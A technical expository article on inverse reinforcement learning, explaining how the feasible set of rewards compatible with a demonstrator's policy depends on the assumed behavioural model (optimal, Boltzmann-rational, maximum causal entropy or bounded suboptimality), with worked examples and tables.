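# How feasible reward sets in inverse reinforcement learning depend on the assumed rationality of the demonstrator

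## Reward inference, behavioural models and feasible sets

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from what it does. What the agent wants is represented as a reward, a number attached to each thing that can happen. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward as given and searches for behaviour that collects a lot of it. Biologists have used the inverse method to understand animals, and engineers use it for tasks such as driving, where people can show good behaviour much more easily than they can write down a score for it.

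Whether the recovered reward has to be the true one depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an engineer who only wants to copy a behaviour can use any reward that helps with the copying. But if the goal is to learn what a person actually prefers, a wrong reward is a failure even if it reproduces the behaviour perfectly.

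### The decision problem

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The discount factor multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later and about 0.35 ten steps later.

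A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The state value V(s) is the expected total discounted reward for an agent that follows π from state s onwards. The action value Q(s, a) is the same expected total for an agent that takes action a in state s and then follows π. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better action a is than the policy's average choice in that state.

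A policy is optimal if no action has a positive advantage in any state. Every finite process of this kind has at least one optimal policy. Some have infinitely many, because when two actions tie for best in a state, an agent can mix them in any proportion and still be optimal.

### Many rewards fit one policy

In inverse reinforcement learning, the analyst sees the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and a demonstrator's policy, and must infer the reward R. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave this problem its standard form for an optimal demonstrator. They characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal, and found the set large enough to be a problem, which they called degeneracy. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note, Russell had already observed in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify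 the reward.

Many reward functions can explain the same optimal behaviour. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy earns the same, so every policy is optimal, including the observed one. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change how policies compare. And if a demonstrator takes one action and never another, this shows that the first is at least as good, but not how bad the second is, so the analyst can make the second action's reward as low as they like without worsening the fit.

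These differences matter once the situation changes. A commuter who always takes the motorway may want to arrive early or may hate traffic lights. If the motorway closes, the two motives can lead to different routes.

For two decades, researchers usually chose among compatible rewards with a tie-breaking rule. Ng and Russell suggested the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones, which can be found efficiently by linear programming. Later researchers proposed other criteria, such as maximum entropy, which favours the most random behaviour that still matches the observations. Then Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, studied the whole set of compatible rewards, which they named the feasible reward set. In their view, each existing algorithm is a choice function that picks one member of the set, and one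 can study the set without committing to a particular choice function.

Theorists adopted the idea. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, write that it has "convincingly sorted out the issue" of ambiguity. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write a little more carefully that the set view "circumvents the ambiguity problem" by postponing the selection of a reward. That seems the better description, because the ambiguity remains. The size of the set shows it, whereas a tie-breaking rule would have hidden it.

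### The feasible set as an inverse image

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues define a reward as feasible if the observed policy is optimal under it. This definition assumes that the demonstrator optimises perfectly. To see how that assumption affects the feasible set, it helps to replace it with a behavioural model that can be varied.

A behavioural model G assigns to every reward R a set G(R) of policies that a demonstrator with that reward might follow. Skalse and Abate use a narrower definition, in which each reward leads to exactly one policy. Sets are more convenient because an optimal demonstrator facing a tie could follow any of several policies. The narrower definition is the special case where G(R) always has one member.

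The feasible reward set of an observed policy π under G is then

F(G, π) = { R : π ∈ G(R) },

that is, every reward for which the observed policy is among those G allows. Mathematicians call this an inverse image. G runs forwards from rewards to behaviour, and F runs backwards from the behaviour to all the rewards that could have led to it.

Different choices of G give different sets from the same policy:

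- If G(R) is the set of all optimal policies for R, the result is the feasible set under the optimality model, for which Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues also derived an explicit formula.
- If G(R) is the single policy in which action probabilities rise exponentially with action value, at a rate set by a parameter β, the result is the feasible set under the Boltzmann-rational model.
- If G(R) contains every policy whose expected reward falls short of the best by at most some amount ε, the result is the feasible set under a suboptimality bound.

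Even assuming that the demonstrator is "optimal" does not fully determine G, because the term can be defined in more than one way. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli require that no action have a positive advantage in any state. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli require only that the policy earn the maximum expected reward from the start, so what the demonstrator would do in states they never reach does not matter. The second condition is weaker and can admit more rewards.

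Researchers who work on feasible sets already recognise that these sets depend on how the demonstrator is assumed to behave. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, treat an inverse reinforcement learning problem as incomplete until someone specifies a "model of behavior", and they index the symbol for the feasible set by that model. Their *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) tabulates the feasible sets for a demonstrator who is optimal, one who also values randomness, and one whose losses are bounded. For the same observed policy, each assumption imposes a different condition on the reward.

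The feasible set depends on both the demonstrator's policy π and the behavioural model G, which describes how the demonstrator turns rewards into actions. Without G, there is no test for whether a reward belongs to the set, so an analyst who knows π exactly but knows nothing about G cannot exclude any reward. This dependence is easy to overlook when the index G is dropped in conversation.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study imperfect demonstrators with a declared limit on how suboptimal each one is. They call their feasible-set method "model-free" and contrast it with choosing one reward under an assumed model. The label is partly justified, because they need no probabilistic theory of error. They have no β to set and need not say which mistakes are likelier than others. But they do need the limits, and their guarantees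 depend on the assumption that the declared limits exclude none of the rewards they are trying to recover. In the notation above, they have picked a permissive G, one with many policies in each G(R). This is safer than a strict G, but it still assumes something about how well the demonstrator performs.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) notes that different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Researchers in both inverse reinforcement learning and dynamic discrete choice, the economists' version of the problem, respond by imposing a model that links policy to reward.

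Reporting a single feasible set spares the analyst from choosing one reward, but not from assuming a model G. To avoid relying on one model, the analyst could compute the feasible set under every G they take seriously and report the union of these sets. However, it is far from obvious that this union would exclude any rewards.

### Three sources of doubt

An analyst can be unsure about a reward because the data are limited, because many rewards fit the data under the same model, or because the model is in doubt. More data affects these three kinds of uncertainty quite differently.

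Limited data is the most familiar problem, and the statistical theory of feasible sets is largely about it. Analysts have to estimate the policy, and often the transition probabilities too, from a finite number of recorded actions. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli measure the error by the Hausdorff distance, which is small when every reward in either set, true or estimated, has a close neighbour in the other. They proved that in small finite environments the number of samples needed in the worst case grows with the cube of the number of decision steps and with the inverse square of the error the analyst will tolerate. Simple uniform sampling comes close to that limit. More data therefore removes this uncertainty in small environments, but Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli showed that without further assumptions nobody can learn the set efficiently when the state space is large or continuous.

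The multiplicity of rewards does not go away. It is there with infinite data, and it is what a feasible set records.

Uncertainty about the behavioural model also remains with infinite data, and a single feasible set does not capture it. In Skalse and Abate's formulation, the demonstrator follows a rule g and the analyst assumes a rule f, each of which maps a reward to a policy. A demonstrator with reward R produces the policy g(R), and the analyst, with unlimited data, settles on some reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). If f and g differ, the analyst's model is misspecified, and R′ may be far from R. If no reward produces the observed policy under f, the feasible set is empty, which reveals the misspecification. If some reward does fit, the analyst cannot detect the misspecification from the observed policy.

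In a statement such as "with 95% probability the estimated set is accurate", the 95% therefore covers only sampling error in the set for one G, not the possibility that G is wrong.

Skalse and Abate do not expect anyone to eliminate misspecification for human demonstrators, because that would require a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour, which would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. Most standard models assume exponential discounting and indifference to risk, but psychologists have found that people often depart from both. Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 impossibility theorems show that an analyst cannot learn both the model and the reward from behaviour alone.

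From here on, we assume that the analyst knows the demonstrator's policy and the workings of the environment exactly. This removes sampling error, leaving only the multiplicity of rewards and uncertainty about G. The demonstrator's discount factor is part of G because it affects which policy a given reward leads to, so an analyst who is unsure of the discount factor is also unsure of G. Van der Laan and colleagues treat the discount factor as known because choices do not reveal it without extra assumptions.

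### Two options and a square

A very small example, in which the demonstrator makes one decision, is enough to draw the feasible reward sets. The demonstrator can take a reward x now, which ends the episode, or receive nothing now and collect a reward y one step later, which also ends it. Both x and y lie between −1 and 1, and the discount factor is 0.9 unless stated otherwise.

The action value of taking x now is x, and that of waiting is 0.9y. There is only one decision, so the policy is a single number p, the probability of taking x now, and the state value at the start is px + 0.9(1 − p)y. The advantage of taking x now is therefore (1 − p)(x − 0.9y). If x is 0.5, y is 0.8 and the demonstrator picks at random with p = 0.5, the action values are 0.5 and 0.72, the state value is 0.61, and the advantage of taking x now is −0.11.

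The possible rewards are pairs (x, y) that form a square, with x on the horizontal axis, y on the vertical axis and the zero reward at the centre. In the bottom right corner, x is at its maximum and y at its minimum, and the reverse is true in the top left. If the analyst observes p and assumes a G, the feasible set is the region of the square made up of the points that G connects with p.

The square limits the size of rewards for convenience. Without some limit, feasible sets under the usual models would be unbounded, and the share of rewards that are feasible would not be meaningful. That share is useful for comparing sets, but it is not a probability. Lazzati and Metelli, in their paper on reward centroids, showed that a uniform distribution over such a box introduces a bias, because it makes some policies more likely than others before the analyst has observed anything.

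Now suppose the demonstrator always takes x now, and the analyst is undecided between two crude models, chosen only because they are easy to draw. In the first, the demonstrator takes x if it is positive and waits if it is negative, regardless of y. In the second, the demonstrator ignores the delay and chooses the larger of x and y. In a tie, either choice is allowed. The feasible set is the right half of the square, where x ≥ 0, under the first model, and the triangle below the rising diagonal, where x ≥ y, under the second.

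The union of the two regions contains every reward that is feasible under at least one of the models, and covers five eighths of the square. The intersection contains the rewards that are feasible under both, and covers three eighths. An analyst who doesn't know which model is right should not use the intersection, even though its smaller size makes it look more informative, because it can exclude the true reward. Suppose the demonstrator looks at x alone, and the true reward is x = 0.2, y = 0.9. They take x now, as observed. The point (0.2, 0.9) is above the diagonal, so it is in the union but not in the intersection.

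Intersections are appropriate when several constraints hold at the same time. Kim and colleagues intersect the sets from several demonstrators because they assume the same underlying reward must satisfy every demonstrator's limit. Lazzati and Metelli, in the robustness paper, do the same with separate pieces of feedback about one reward. Each new constraint can only shrink the region or leave it unchanged. A union can only grow or stay the same as candidate models are added. It is sure to contain the true reward if the true model is in the family, which gives an analyst a reason to make the family broad, but a broader family can also produce a larger region. If the union fills the whole square, it is vacuous, because the analyst already knew before observing the demonstrator that the true reward was somewhere in the square.

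## How optimal and noisily optimal demonstrators give different sets

Most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms use one of three behavioural models, which Skalse and Abate call the standard ones. The demonstrator acts optimally, is Boltzmann-rational, or maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly (the maximum-causal-entropy model). Each model has a formula that generates every reward compatible with a given policy. Each formula has two terms, one shared by all three models and one that depends on the assumed rationality.

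### Deriving the set for an optimal demonstrator

In every state the advantages, weighted by the probabilities of the actions, must average to zero, because each one is measured against the policy's own average. Under an optimal policy none of them is positive, so every action with a positive probability has an advantage of exactly zero. A reward is therefore feasible if and only if, in every state s,

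- A(s, a) = 0 for each action a that the demonstrator sometimes takes, and
- A(s, a) ≤ 0 for each action a that the demonstrator never takes.

Metelli and colleagues (2021) credit this result to *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and call it the implicit form. An analyst can use it to check a candidate reward, but only after computing the advantages under that reward.

The explicit form builds the feasible rewards directly. It starts from the fact that an action value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever state comes next:

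Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Since Q(s, a) = A(s, a) + V(s), rearranging gives

R(s, a) = A(s, a) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

This follows from the definitions alone, so it holds whether or not the policy is optimal. To use it, the analyst must know the discount factor γ and the transition probabilities P.

Optimality comes in at the next step, when the analyst replaces A(s, a) using the two conditions above. For actions the demonstrator takes, A is zero. For the others it is −ζ(s, a), where ζ (zeta) can be any number that is zero or more. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, write the result compactly as

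r = −Bζ + (E − γP)V.

The three letters B, E and P are operators, which turn one table of numbers into another:

- E copies the value of a state onto every action available there, so (EV)(s, a) = V(s).
- P averages the value of the next state, so (PV)(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).
- B keeps ζ(s, a) where the demonstrator never takes action a in state s, and puts zero everywhere else.

Conversely, the formula gives a feasible reward r for any function V and any non-negative ζ. Under r, V satisfies the equation that defines the demonstrator's value function, and that equation has only one solution because γ is below 1. So V is the demonstrator's value function, and the advantages are −Bζ. None of them is positive, so the demonstrator is optimal. The feasible set therefore consists of exactly the rewards that the formula gives over all choices of V and non-negative ζ.

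### The penalty and the shaping term

The first term, −Bζ, penalises actions the demonstrator never takes. It depends on the policy but not on the environment, and the observed behaviour doesn't limit its size. If the analyst restricts rewards to between 0 and 1, Poiani and colleagues bound each penalty by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for a discount factor of 0.9. The observed policy is the only optimal one if all the penalties are strictly positive, while every policy is optimal if they are all zero.

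The second term, (E − γP)V, depends on the environment but not on the policy. It adds V(s) to the reward for acting in state s and subtracts γ times the expected V of the next state. At the next step, it adds the V of that next state, which, after discounting, cancels the subtracted amount on average. This repeats along the whole path, leaving only V at the starting state, whatever the agent does. The term therefore adds the same amount to the expected total reward of every policy, so it cannot change which policy is best. Researchers call it potential shaping, after a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues.

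The cancellation works only if γ is the demonstrator's own discount factor and P gives the transition probabilities the demonstrator faces. The feasible set therefore depends on an assumption about the demonstrator's patience, even though patience seems to have little to do with optimality.

Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the corresponding formula for tasks that last a fixed number of steps with no discounting. Their printed version has a plus sign before the next step's value where there should be a minus, which Metelli and colleagues (2023) give correctly. Even without a discount factor, the formula assumes that the demonstrator gives equal weight to every step up to the last one and none to anything later.

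B depends only on whether an action's probability is zero, not on its exact value. As Metelli and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper, an optimal demonstrator takes an action with nonzero probability only if the action is optimal. Two optimal demonstrators who avoid the same actions have the same feasible set, even if one takes an action once in a thousand visits and the other takes it every other visit.

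### States the demonstrator never visits

The derivation used the older, stricter definition of optimality, which also covers states the demonstrator never reaches. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, use the newer, weaker definition, which covers only the states the demonstrator reaches. In their setting, the analyst has a fixed set of recordings and cannot ask the demonstrator for more information, so the analyst may never learn the policy in unvisited states.

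Suppose that in the two-option example, waiting leads to a second choice between rewards y and z, and the demonstrator always takes x immediately. Under the older definition, the analyst also needs to know what the demonstrator would have chosen after waiting. If that choice is y, the feasible rewards satisfy y ≥ z and x ≥ 0.9y. Under the newer definition, the only condition is x ≥ 0.9 max(y, z), so the feasible set also includes rewards with z > y, provided x ≥ 0.9z. The two sets are equal when the demonstrator visits every state.

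The choice between these two definitions matters much less than whether the analyst allows for mistakes.

### Noisy demonstrators

Both noisy models give every action a positive probability. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(βQ\*(s, a)), where Q\* is the value of taking a now and acting optimally from then on. A larger β means fewer mistakes. The model is a little odd because the demonstrator makes mistakes but values each action as if all their later actions will be optimal.

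A maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator takes their own future randomness into account. They maximise expected discounted reward plus λ times the entropy of their action probabilities at each step, where entropy measures randomness and is highest when all actions are equally likely. The resulting probabilities are again exponential in an action value, at rate 1/λ, but that value includes future entropy bonuses. Skalse and Abate justify this model in terms of limited rationality, using the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train and a route with several changes that is slightly faster if no connection fails. An optimal traveller might take the faster route, but a traveller who knows they are prone to slips may prefer the direct train.

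Researchers also call this the entropy-regularised model, and still commonly use it. For example, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about choosing which environments to watch a demonstrator in, and assumes that the demonstrator follows the unique entropy-regularised optimal policy in each one.

To find the Boltzmann set, take logarithms. For two actions a and b in the same state,

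Q\*(s, a) − Q\*(s, b) = (1/β) ln [π(a | s) / π(b | s)].

If β is known, the analyst can compute the right-hand side from the observed policy. The most likely action in a state is also the best one, so its advantage over optimal behaviour is zero, and every other action falls short by an amount that the equation supplies. Putting this into the same bookkeeping identity as before gives

R(s, a) = (1/β) ln [π(a | s) / max π(· | s)] + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

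where max π(· | s) is the probability of the most likely action in s. For the maximum-causal-entropy model, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that the feasible rewards are exactly

R(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

In both formulas V can be any function of the state, and each choice of V gives one reward.

The shaping term is the same as for an optimal demonstrator, but the penalty differs. For an optimal demonstrator, the penalty on untaken actions can be any non-negative number, while for a noisily optimal one it is a particular number that the analyst calculates from the action probabilities. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same contrast between a greedy policy, which reveals only which action has the highest value, and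 a policy with regularised randomness, which also reveals the relative differences in value.

That paper also shows that the condition under which an analyst can identify the reward from several demonstrators stays the same if entropy is replaced with another smooth, strongly convex measure of randomness. But the analyst recovers a different reward from the same policies under each measure, even though each answer is equally precise.

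The two noisy models can disagree in this way too, even when λ = 1/β. They agree in the two-option example because the demonstrator has nothing left to decide after waiting. Suppose instead that after waiting the demonstrator can press either of two buttons, both worth y. With β = 1, a Boltzmann demonstrator values waiting at 0.9y, and the second button makes no difference. A maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator with λ = 1 values it at 0.9(y + ln 2), because choosing between the buttons at random earns a bonus of ln 2. If the analyst sees someone wait 80% of the time, then 0.9y − x must be 1.386 under the first model and 0.762 under the second, so no reward is feasible under both.

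### What each model leaves undetermined

Cao and colleagues explain the size of their set by counting. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n numbers free, which are the values V(s), because the policy contains no direct information about the value function.

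By the same count, the Boltzmann set also has n free numbers. For an optimal demonstrator who takes just one action in each state, the free numbers are the n values and the n(k − 1) penalties. These total nk, the number of unknown rewards, so the feasible set is full-dimensional, unlike the Boltzmann set. It still has boundaries because the penalties can't be negative.

Skalse and Abate express these results as changes an analyst could make to the reward without changing the policy. For both noisy models, the only such changes are potential shaping and, if the reward may also depend on the next state, moving reward between possible next states while keeping each action's expected reward the same. Doubling the reward does change the policy because it makes the demonstrator's choices more extreme, so the scale of the reward is determined as long as β or λ is known.

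They also proved that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by these changes and multiplication by a positive constant. A noisy demonstrator therefore reveals the complete ranking of policies in the environment where the demonstrator was observed. Skalse and Abate add the conditions that the analyst must use the reward in that same environment and that the demonstrator must actually follow the assumed model.

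An optimal demonstrator almost never reveals the complete ranking of policies. Unless the environment has only one state and two actions, there are always two rewards that have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently.

One state and three actions are enough to see why. Call the actions a, b and c, and suppose the demonstrator always takes a. The feasible rewards are those where a is worth at least as much as b and at least as much as c. Here are three of them, with the reward for a first:

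- (1, 0.9, 0)
- (1, 0.1, 0)
- (1, 0, 0.9)

The third reward ranks c above b, while the other two rank b above c, so the analyst can't tell which of the two is better. The first two rewards agree on the order of the actions but still rank policies differently. Tossing a coin between a and c earns 0.5 on average per step under both, while always taking b earns 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second. To rank mixed policies, the analyst needs to know how far apart the actions' rewards are, and a demonstrator who never takes b or c provides no information about that.

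This problem can't arise with one state and only two actions. If a is better than b, policies rank by how often they take a, however much better a is. Some cases with three actions also avoid it. If a demonstrator who takes every optimal action takes a and b but never c, policies rank by how rarely they take c. The problem returns with two states and two actions in each, because the demonstrator's choices show which action is better in each state but not whether a mistake in one state loses more reward than a mistake in the other.

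Skalse and Abate's results about optimality apply to a demonstrator who takes every optimal action at least sometimes. The definition of feasibility in the derivation above is looser, since it allows the demonstrator to never take an action that is tied for best. A demonstrator who always takes action a could then have the reward (1, 1, 0), or even (0, 0, 0), so the policy doesn't determine which other policies are optimal.

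Now let the demonstrator take a, b and c with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a is worth ln 2 ≈ 0.693 more than b, and b is worth ln 3 ≈ 1.099 more than c. This determines the rewards up to a constant added to all three, which doesn't affect the ranking. Under the optimality model, the demonstrator must be indifferent among all three actions.

### The two-option example

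Suppose first that the demonstrator in the two-option example always waits for y instead of taking x now. The value at the start is then 0.9y. Taking x now is the only untaken action, so it alone has a penalty, and the explicit formula becomes x = 0.9y − ζ with ζ ≥ 0. The feasible set is therefore

x ≤ 0.9y.

The boundary is a straight line through the centre of the square, so this region is exactly half the square. Under the Boltzmann model, the feasible set is empty for every finite β, because a Boltzmann demonstrator would sometimes take x.

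Now suppose the demonstrator waits 80% of the time. An optimal demonstrator mixes two actions only if they tie, so there is no penalty left and x = 0.9y. For a Boltzmann demonstrator, the odds of four to one in favour of waiting mean that exp(β(0.9y − x)) = 4, and so

0.9y − x = ln 4 / β.

| Assumed model | Feasible rewards | Where the line meets the edge of the square | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
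| Optimality | 0.9y − x = 0 | (−0.9, −1) and (0.9, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Boltzmann, β = 2 | 0.9y − x = 0.693 | (−1, −0.34) and (0.21, 1) | (−0.40, 0.33) |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 0.9y − x = 1.386 | (−1, 0.43) and (−0.49, 1) | (−0.74, 0.71) |

These are three parallel lines, so no reward is in more than one of the sets, even though the analyst has the same perfect knowledge of the same policy in all three cases. As β grows, the Boltzmann line moves towards the optimality line, because a very reliable demonstrator who still takes the other option a fifth of the time must be close to indifferent between the two.

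The three sets also lead to different predictions. Suppose someone adds 0.05 to the reward for taking x now. Under the optimality model, this breaks the tie, so the share of immediate choices should rise from 20% to 100%. Under the Boltzmann model, it should rise only to about 22% with β = 2 and about 21% with β = 1.

The optimality model is also extremely sensitive to rare choices. If a demonstrator always waits, half the square is feasible, but if they wait 999 times out of 1,000, only the line x = 0.9y remains. If the one exception was a mistake, it has led the analyst to rule out almost every reward, quite possibly including the true one.

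### A smaller set is not always better evidence

Preferring the method that produces the smaller set makes sense when the behavioural model is the same and the data differ. If a second observation shrinks the set, the analyst has learned something from it. But in the table above the data are identical, and each set is thin because the analyst assumed an exact rule for how rewards become probabilities. A looser rule, such as a bound on how much reward the demonstrator loses by choosing badly, would widen the line into a band, which would be less specific about the reward but would contain the true reward more often.

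Metelli and colleagues (2021) mention two ways to learn how bad an optimal expert's untaken actions are. One can observe the expert in several environments, or assume that its action probabilities depend on the action values, as in the Boltzmann model. Both make the feasible set smaller, but only the first does so by adding observations.

The observed policy isn't enough to determine which assumption is right. Under optimality, at least one reward always fits because, as Lazzati and colleagues note, the analyst can assign 0 to the demonstrator's actions and −1 to all others. Under maximum causal entropy, Cao and colleagues' theorem shows that every policy that gives all actions a positive probability has a reward that fits it, and the Boltzmann formula shows the same for the Boltzmann model. So if there is no limit on the size of rewards, a demonstrator who takes every action with positive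 probability is compatible with all three models.

### Choosing a reward from the middle of the set

An analyst sometimes needs a single reward, for instance to plan in a new environment where the feasible rewards lead to different policies. One approach is to set a rule for choosing one from the feasible set. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, uses a least-squares criterion to select one reward from the maximum-causal-entropy set, which gives estimation a clear target even though shaping leaves the reward undetermined.

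Lazzati and Metelli, in their paper on reward centroids, take the average of the feasible set. They sort earlier methods into three groups. Some pick an arbitrary feasible reward, which may not be the true one. Others plan for the least favourable feasible reward, which can be too cautious. A third group minimises the average loss over the feasible rewards, and Lazzati and Metelli prefer this as a compromise. Because the value of a policy is linear in the reward, the policy with the smallest average loss is the best policy for the average reward.

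The feasible set is unbounded, so one must bound it before taking an average. Lazzati and Metelli bound it by limiting the size of the value and advantage functions rather than the rewards themselves. Within these limits, every policy the model is meant to cover has a feasible region of equal volume, so the averaging does not favour some policies before the analyst has seen any behaviour.

With this choice the average, or centroid, has a short formula under each model. Up to a change of scale and an added constant, the rewards for visited states are:

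- under optimality, 1 for the demonstrator's action and 0 for every other action;
- under maximum causal entropy, ln π(a | s);
- under the Boltzmann model, ln [π(a | s) / max π(· | s)].

These results follow almost directly from the explicit formulas. The limits on V are symmetric around zero, so the shaping term averages to zero, leaving only the term that depends on rationality. Under optimality, the penalty for each untaken action ranges from zero to the same limit, so it averages half that limit whether the action is slightly or much worse than the optimal one.

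If the assumed model is correct, planning with the centroid of its feasible reward set in the original environment produces a policy that is also optimal for the demonstrator's true reward. This is not guaranteed in new environments. Lazzati and Metelli tested the method on a ten-by-ten grid where an agent could move in four directions or stay put, then reversed the effect of each move, so that "left" moved the agent right. Agents that planned with the centroids mostly tried to repeat the demonstrator's actions in the states the demonstrator had visited. This is reasonable with so little information, but it is closer to copying the demonstrator than to learning what the demonstrator wanted.

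The centroid, like the set, depends on the behavioural model. The midpoints in the table show this for the demonstrator who waits 80% of the time, though they are plain midpoints inside the square, without Lazzati and Metelli's weighting. Under optimality the midpoint is (0, 0), a reward under which all behaviour is equally good. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1 it is about (−0.74, 0.71), where taking x now is about as bad as the later reward is good.

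Even the two noisy models can lead an agent to behave differently. Suppose a demonstrator chooses evenly between two actions in one state and splits 90 to 10 in another. Under the Boltzmann centroid, the best action has a reward of 0 in both states. Under the maximum-causal-entropy centroid, it has a reward of ln 0.5 = −0.69 in the first state and ln 0.9 = −0.11 in the second. In a new environment where an agent can stay in either state, an agent using the maximum-causal-entropy centroid will go to the state where the demonstrator was more decisive, while one using the Boltzmann centroid will have no preference. This is because a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator values choosing at random, so if the two states are equally valuable overall, the one with more randomness must offer less reward. The Boltzmann model treats random choices as mistakes, so the analyst doesn't infer a lower reward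 from them.

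## Replacing optimality with a bound on suboptimality

Under the optimality model, one mistake in 1,000 choices forces x = 0.9y in the two-option example. An obvious fix is to assume only that the demonstrator's expected discounted reward falls short of the best available by at most ε. This shortfall is the demonstrator's loss, and the assumption does not specify which mistakes cause it.

If the demonstrator takes x now with probability p, their loss is (1 − p)(x − 0.9y) when x is the better option and p(0.9y − x) when waiting is better. The feasible set is therefore a band:

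−ε/p ≤ x − 0.9y ≤ ε/(1 − p).

For ε = 0.1, one slip in 1,000 now makes almost no difference to the feasible set. A demonstrator who always waits gives x − 0.9y ≤ 0.1, and one who waits 999 times out of 1,000 gives x − 0.9y ≤ 0.1001. The second demonstrator also gives a lower limit of −100 on x − 0.9y, but that limit is far outside the square.

The band also protects against choosing the wrong model of noise. For the demonstrator who waits 80% of the time, optimality and the two Boltzmann models gave three parallel lines with no reward in common. A bound of 0.28 gives a band that contains all three lines, but this band covers about 63% of the square, so the analyst loses most of the information about the reward.

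For a demonstrator who always waits, the set is x − 0.9y ≤ ε, and it grows like this:

| Declared bound ε | Share of the square that is feasible |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
| 1 | 89% |
| 1.5 | 98% |
| 1.9 | 100% |

A bound of 1.9 is vacuous because the loss from waiting is at most 1.9 for any reward in the square, with the worst case at x = 1, y = −1. In general, a bound becomes vacuous when it reaches the observed policy's largest loss under any reward the analyst considers. This threshold is lower for more random demonstrators. It is 1.52 for someone who waits 80% of the time and 0.95 for someone who decides by coin toss.

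A bound can also be too small. Suppose the true reward is x = 0.9, y = 0.3, and the demonstrator waits anyway, perhaps out of habit. Waiting is worth 0.27, so they lose 0.63, and a declared bound of 0.5 excludes the true reward. A bound of 0.63 would just include it, but the feasible set would then cover about 78% of the square.

### One optimal demonstrator and several weaker ones

Poiani and colleagues use bounds to add information to the optimality model. They assume that one demonstrator is optimal and that, for each other demonstrator i, there is a known bound ξᵢ (xi) on how far i's value falls below the optimal demonstrator's in any state. For example, a racing team can watch professionals, test drivers and young talents on the same track.

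The paper's small example has two states. In S₀, the optimal demonstrator takes action A₁ and the weaker one takes A₂. In S₁, both take the same action. Optimality gives r(S₀, A₁) ≥ r(S₀, A₂). The bound on the weaker demonstrator's suboptimality adds r(S₀, A₁) − r(S₀, A₂) ≤ ξ, which rules out some reward functions whenever ξ is below 1, since rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The two-option example shows the same effect. If an optimal demonstrator always waits, half the square is feasible. If a second demonstrator always takes x now and loses at most 0.5 by doing so, the condition becomes 0 ≤ 0.9y − x ≤ 0.5, which leaves about 23% of the square.

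In larger problems the bounds act on ζ, the penalty for actions the optimal demonstrator never takes. With rewards between 0 and 1, optimality alone allows penalties of up to 1/(1 − γ). Poiani and colleagues prove that weaker demonstrator i adds a linear constraint for each possible starting state s′:

Σ dᵢ(s | s′) πᵢ(a | s) ζ(s, a) ≤ ξᵢ.

Here dᵢ(s | s′) is the expected discounted number of times that demonstrator i visits s after starting in s′. The sum runs over all states and the actions that the optimal demonstrator never takes. The left-hand side is the total penalty that demonstrator i incurs, which equals what they lose by not acting optimally.

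No single penalty can therefore exceed ξᵢ divided by how often demonstrator i incurs it. If they always take the penalized action in a given state, the penalty is at most ξᵢ. If they take it one time in ten and never return to that state, the penalty can be ten times as large. Penalties on actions that no demonstrator takes remain as unconstrained as before.

A weaker demonstrator is therefore most useful when they act quite differently from the optimal one but lose little return. One who copies the optimal demonstrator adds no information, and neither does one whose bound is 1/(1 − γ) or more. If the policies have to be estimated from samples, the number of samples needed grows, in the worst case, as the weaker demonstrators' action probabilities get smaller.

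None of this relaxes the assumption of optimality. If the best driver on the team makes a small but systematic mistake, the optimality condition excludes the true reward from the feasible set, whatever the value of ξ.

### A known range and a graded score

Lazzati and colleagues assume that a single demonstrator's loss lies in a known range from L to U. When L = 0, this is the ordinary upper bound on suboptimality. A positive L also requires the demonstrator to be suboptimal, which rules out any reward under which the demonstrator would be optimal.

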